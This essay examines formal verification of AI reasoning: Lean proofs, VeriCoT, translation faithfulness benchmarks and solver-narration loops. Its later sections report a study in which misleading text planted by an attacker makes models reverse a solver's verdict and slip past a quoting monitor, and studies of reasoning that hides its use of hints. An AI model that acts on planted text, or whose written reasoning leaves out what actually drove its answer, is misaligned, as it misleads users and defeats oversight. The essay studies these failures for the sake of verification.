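An account that matches a model perfectly also reproduces the model's mistakes. The 2-SAT network misclassifies about one formula in 400, and a program that matched it perfectly would misclassify the same ones. Hadad and colleagues started only from images that their classifiers labelled correctly, but the verifier could also certify a circuit for a traffic sign that the network misclassifies. A certified match to the model therefore does not establish a match to the domain, which requires a separate comparison with something outside the network, such as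 the rules of Othello or the streets of Manhattan.

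## Can logic check the reasoning a model writes down?

Checking a language model's written reasoning doesn't require any knowledge of the network that produced it. The standard is logic, in which a step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Computers can already apply this standard to mathematical proofs far too long for a person to read. Ordinary prose is harder to check because a person or program must first translate it into logic, and the translation may be wrong.

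### The prover and the kernel

In a proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose Lean already has a proof that the square of every even number is even. To apply it to 6, a prover must supply the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even, such as the calculation 6 = 2 × 3. The kernel checks the proof that 6 is even, then accepts the result as a proof that 36 is even. It would reject the same attempt with 7, because there is no valid proof that 7 is even.

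The check doesn't depend on whether a mathematician wrote the proof or a language model found it after thousands of guesses. A bad guess only wastes time. Marabou's proof certificates work on the same principle. A user still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the final statement, including every definition it uses.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to read them, but a reader does need to confirm that the final theorem matches Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. The proof must also have no gaps, because Lean lets a user mark an unfinished step with "sorry" and carry on. Anthropic reported that the proof has no unfinished steps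 and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The project also compared the theorem's statement with the one already in Lean's main library and checked the proof with a second, independent kernel.

According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

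A proof can also be certified before anyone understands it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems stay NP-hard even for someone who wants an approximation only slightly better than a standard method gives. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and said that it drops the names of earlier results without explaining why they apply. The day after the release, apparently no human had understood the proof, as Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports. But it came with a Lean certificate, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether the paper makes sense. (Only some of the 372 results that OpenAI released together had one.)

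Checking the statement takes more work here than for Fermat's theorem, because the definitions must specify what counts as an efficient algorithm and as an approximation. If one of them were wrong, the proof could still be valid, but it would prove a different theorem.

### What a certificate covers

The same limit applies to proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

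The specifications came from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, rather than the sample a fuzz test tries, and hold within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

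The proofs give a strong guarantee against crashes but guarantee little else. An image-decoding library could return a blank picture for every file and still meet the specification. The proofs also don't cover functions that the tests never call.

Proofs about compiled code have the advantage that nobody has to trust the compiler. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, work from the source code instead. Their tools translate cryptographic programs from Rust into Lean, AI provers write the correctness proofs, and Lean checks them. Anyone who relies on the result must also trust the translation tools. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argue that choosing the specification and the model of the program is the difficult part now that AI has made proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that sells formal verification,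 so they have an interest in saying this, but the blank pictures support their claim.

A proof assistant certifies one piece of output, whatever produced it. These certificates would be just as valid if a person had written the proofs, and they give no information about the next proof Claude attempts. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN, by contrast, certifies one network's behaviour over many inputs.

### Charlie's benefits

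Most of what models write is ordinary language, and much of it is about facts rather than theorems. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) built VeriCoT to check this kind of reasoning. A language model translates each sentence into a formula, and a solver called Z3 tests how the formulas relate to each other.

Their main example asks whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. The question says that he was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The model reasons in four sentences:

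1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.

VeriCoT takes the sentences in order and does up to four things with each:

- **Translate.** A language model writes the sentence as a formula. If the existing vocabulary has no term for something, such as a person's age in a given year, the model adds one and tries again.
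- **Test for contradiction.** Z3 checks whether the formula conflicts with what the system has already accepted.
- **Test for entailment.** If the formula already follows, the system accepts it and moves on.
- **Seek premises.** Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, the document or common sense. The system drops any that conflict with what it has accepted, and Z3 tests whether the rest are enough to make the formula follow.

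A sentence that fails gets one of three labels: untranslatable, contradictory or ungrounded. The whole chain passes only if every sentence follows.

The first sentence repeats the question, so it is identical to its premise. The second doesn't follow from Charlie's birth year alone, because the solver also needs a premise relating ages to years. The model supplies the commonsense premise that a person's age in any year is at most that year minus their birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the second sentence then follows. The third follows from the document, whose limit of 21 is less strict, and the fourth follows from the other three.

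Feng and colleagues add that if the second sentence had wrongly said "at most 15", the system would report a contradiction. This is wrong for the premise as they formalise it, which only sets an upper limit of 18. A boy of 14 is under both limits, so "at most 15" is compatible with the premise, though it doesn't follow from it. To get a contradiction, the system would also need a lower limit, for instance that a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year minus one. Charlie would then have to be 17 or 18.

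The slip matters because it changes which part of the system has to catch the error. Z3 alone can detect a contradiction, but a sentence that merely doesn't follow goes to the language model, which then looks for premises to support a false claim. If it finds none, the system labels the sentence ungrounded. But it could also propose that Charlie has not yet turned 16, and Z3 would find no contradiction because nothing accepted so far rules that out.

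### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, using three datasets. ProofWriter has small sets of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about tax law. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Correct answers among those that pass | Correct answers overall | Correct answers among those that fail |
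|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

Passing VeriCoT's check is good evidence that an answer is right on ProofWriter, but very weak evidence on BioASQ, where answers whose reasoning fails are right almost as often. ProofWriter probably suits the method because its rules are already close to logic. About 56% of correct answers pass on ProofWriter, 26% on BioASQ and 17% on SARA. VeriCoT still passes far more than an earlier system, Explanation-Refiner, which passed 14.8% of chains on ProofWriter, 1.5% on BioASQ and 6.8% on SARA.

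A pass also guarantees much less than a Lean proof of the right statement. Between 6% and 16% of the passing chains end in a wrong answer, and the cause is probably a formula that didn't match its sentence or a false premise, rather than an error in Z3. These figures measure only final answers, so they don't show how many of the individual steps that passed were sound.

The system can also send the problems it finds back to the model, which then revises its reasoning. With these revisions, the pass rate rose by an average of 46% in relative terms, and the share of questions with a certified and correct answer rose by 41%. The smaller second gain suggests that the extra certificates were slightly less reliable than the original ones.

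### Mathematical steps

For mathematics, Lean can replace Z3. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) split a model's solution into steps and had GPT-4o write a Lean theorem for each one. If a step rearranges an inequality, for example, the theorem takes the old inequality as its premise and the new one as its conclusion. Another model, trained to write Lean proofs, then tried to prove each theorem. A single step is usually much easier to prove than a whole problem, and the prover could prove more than 80% of the theorems in a limited number of attempts.

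Each step ends up in one of four states: it needs no check, GPT-4o couldn't formalise it, the prover proved it, or the prover failed to prove it. A failed proof attempt is hard to interpret, because the step may be wrong, the theorem may misstate it, or the proof may be too difficult for the prover. Some correct steps are never turned into theorems, because much of geometry and combinatorics is awkward to formalise in Lean.

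Safe therefore scores each solution instead of rejecting it for one failure. A small trained network converts the sequence of states into a score between 0 and 1. The system combines this with a score from another model that judges reasoning, then picks the solution with the highest combined score out of five. The kernel guarantees each proof of a single step, but trained networks choose the solution, so the final answer has no certificate.

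Research mathematics is harder still to formalise, because it often uses concepts that no formal library contains yet. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary language. A model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks the modules one at a time. In one olympiad solution, a lemma had shown that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later module wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, and the checker caught the mistake. A set containing just 1 and −2, for example, satisfies the first condition but not the second.

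On 200 competition proofs, the modular method and a model that read the whole proof each found about 90% of the faulty steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the known errors in longer research papers. However, the method has no proof-checking kernel, so only a model judges whether each module is correct.

### Errors that disappear in translation

A formula is faithful to a sentence if the two have the same meaning. In Charlie's example, the last formula is slightly unfaithful because it leaves out the year in "he qualifies in 2023". A sentence stating that he qualifies in 2030, when he will be 24 or 25, could receive the same formula and pass. The example is simplified, and a real translation might include the year. But Z3 works only with the formulas, so it couldn't detect the omission. Like the embedding gap between metres and a network's raw inputs,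 this gap is outside what the checker can prove.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect some unfaithful translations without anyone comparing meanings, which they describe in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had marked as error-free, and had a model alter each step slightly to make it false. A faithful translator should turn a false step into a false theorem. If a prover can instead prove the theorem in Lean, the translator must have changed the meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. The opposite failure is error induction, where a true step becomes a theorem that the prover can refute.

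In both cases the evidence is a proof accepted by the kernel. The test still depends on the altered steps being false, and three language models classified 97.8% of them as false. The test can also miss translations that lose a step's meaning. For example, a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

One altered step shows how silent correction can happen. The original step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and contains the number 45, which the researchers changed to 51, making the step false. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, declared x to be a natural number when it translated the altered step. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became a provable theorem. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly declared x to be a real number.

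The researchers tested four fairly small models trained for translation and four general-purpose ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. All the translation models silently corrected many errors, far more than the general-purpose models did. Goedel, the translation model that handled correct steps best, also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. On those sets, the share of false steps it translated into provable statements rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points when a simple script, rather than a model, altered the steps.

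Cornish and colleagues think the specialised models fix errors as a side effect of being trained to produce correct Lean. Fixing small slips may be useful to someone formalising a textbook, but it is a serious fault in a system for checking reasoning. The translator removes the error before the kernel checks the step, and the kernel then accepts a valid proof of the corrected step.

Translating a whole problem is no easier. Lean rejects a badly formed statement but accepts a well-formed one that leaves something out, such as a translation that requires only a number with some property when the original problem requires the smallest such number. Problems that involve finding an unknown value are also hard to translate, because a theorem has to assert something. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) found that single-stage translation systems inserted guessed answers at a rate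 of 70.9% in their tests.

Their own system reduced this to 2.7%. It divides the translation into stages, and a second model compares each draft with the original problem. For 73.3% of a set of competition problems, at least one of four attempts both compiled and matched the original, compared with 42.0% for a specialised model from the Goedel family. With a single attempt, the figures were 50.3% and 26.7%. These percentages are uncertain because a language model judged whether translations matched.

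### Premises from a model

Even a perfect translation would not show that the premises are true. When Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT without generated premises, it passed only 3.3% of chains on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Nearly all the chains it passes therefore depend on premises that a language model wrote.

The solver can test whether a premise is consistent with the others and strong enough, but not whether it is true. A premise that just restates an unsupported sentence passes both tests. VeriCoT can therefore use another model to check whether the document supports a premise, or whether a commonsense premise is acceptable. On the tax questions, 93.5% of the premises from documents and 83.9% of the commonsense ones passed this check. If the verdicts were independent, all three premises in a chain that needed three commonsense ones would pass about 59% of the time.

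The list of premises is still useful to a human reviewer. A tax lawyer can reject a bad assumption about household membership without following the logic that uses it. The lawyer could easily miss the same assumption in a paragraph of fluent prose.

### From the verdict to the answer

After the solver finishes, a language model often reports the result and may have to interpret it. For example, to find out whether a system always obeys a rule, a solver searches for a violation, so a verdict of "unsatisfiable" means that the system always obeys the rule. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a certificate covers the verdict but not the sentence the user reads.

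They tested this last step on five open models with up to 20 billion parameters, using small formulas whose verdicts they had checked independently. In normal conditions, the models almost always reported the result correctly. But when an attacker planted misleading text in the material the models read along with the verdict, they told the user the opposite in 61% of trials. In more than half of those, the model repeated the verdict correctly and then stated a conclusion that contradicted it. A monitor that checked only whether the model quoted the solver accurately would have missed these cases.

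A warning in the model's instructions reduced the figure to 14%, but it rose to as much as 43% when the attacker anticipated the warning in the planted text. Huang and Deng also prove that a monitor can catch every reversed conclusion only if it can work out the right conclusion from the verdict. A program that can do this could give the answer itself, in place of the model. For a yes-or-no question, that takes a few lines of ordinary code and stops the reversals completely, provided the formula was right. The largest models may resist planted text better than the ones in the experiment, but answering with code doesn't rely on that. It helps less when the user also wants an explanation, because a model still has to write it.

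### Did the written steps produce the answer?

If the translation, the premises and the final report are all correct, the conclusion follows from the written steps, but the model may have reached it another way. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying, which tracing the model's internal computation had not found.

Researchers had already found a similar gap in the reasoning that models write before they answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and their accuracy fell by up to about a third. Their reasoning justified the choice on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. On many tasks the answer usually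 stayed the same, so the models can't have depended much on the text. Larger models tended to depend on it less.

Those models came before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked its reasoning for any mention of the hint. They found one in 25% of these cases on average for Claude and 39% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

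Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The experiment also measures only one kind of influence, which the researchers planted themselves. Huang and Deng's 2026 results are more recent evidence of a related problem, though in small models and under attack. A model that quotes a verdict correctly and then contradicts it has not based its conclusion on what it just wrote.

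Logic can expose some unfaithful reasoning. If a hint points to a wrong answer, any argument for that answer must contain an invalid step or a false premise, since valid steps can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A good enough check would find the flaw without using the hint. But if the hint is right, the model can choose the answer because of the hint and then write a flawless derivation of it. The derivation correctly passes the check, so the check can't reveal that the model relied on the hint.

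### One answer or the next hundred

Someone who needs a single checked result can ignore how the model found it. The Unique Games Conjecture is a theorem regardless of what happened inside OpenAI's models, and a library proven not to crash is just as safe if Claude found the proof by luck. Human mathematicians also publish proofs that leave out most of how they found them.

The gap matters to someone who wants to predict what the model will do in other cases. Suppose a benefits office reads a hundred of a model's decisions, and each one cites the applicant's age and household and passes the check. The model may still be responding to something that usually goes with eligibility, such as the way people who qualify tend to fill in the form. The office might reasonably conclude that the model applies the rule, and stop checking. If the form then changes, the model's decisions may go wrong, even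 though the certificates for the first hundred are still valid.

If the office kept checking every decision, it would catch approvals that don't follow from the rule. It might not notice that the model more often fails to reach a decision for some kinds of applicant, because a missing derivation isn't a logical error. People who read a model's reasoning to learn what it is trying to do have a similar problem, because every step of a plan can be valid even if the text leaves out why the model chose that plan.

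Developers can close part of the gap by making the answer depend on the checked text. In Charlie's case, the system could discard the model's conclusion and print only what Z3 derives from the premises. The derivation would then produce the answer rather than just justify it. The premises would still come from the model, and the derivation wouldn't show why the model wrote those premises.
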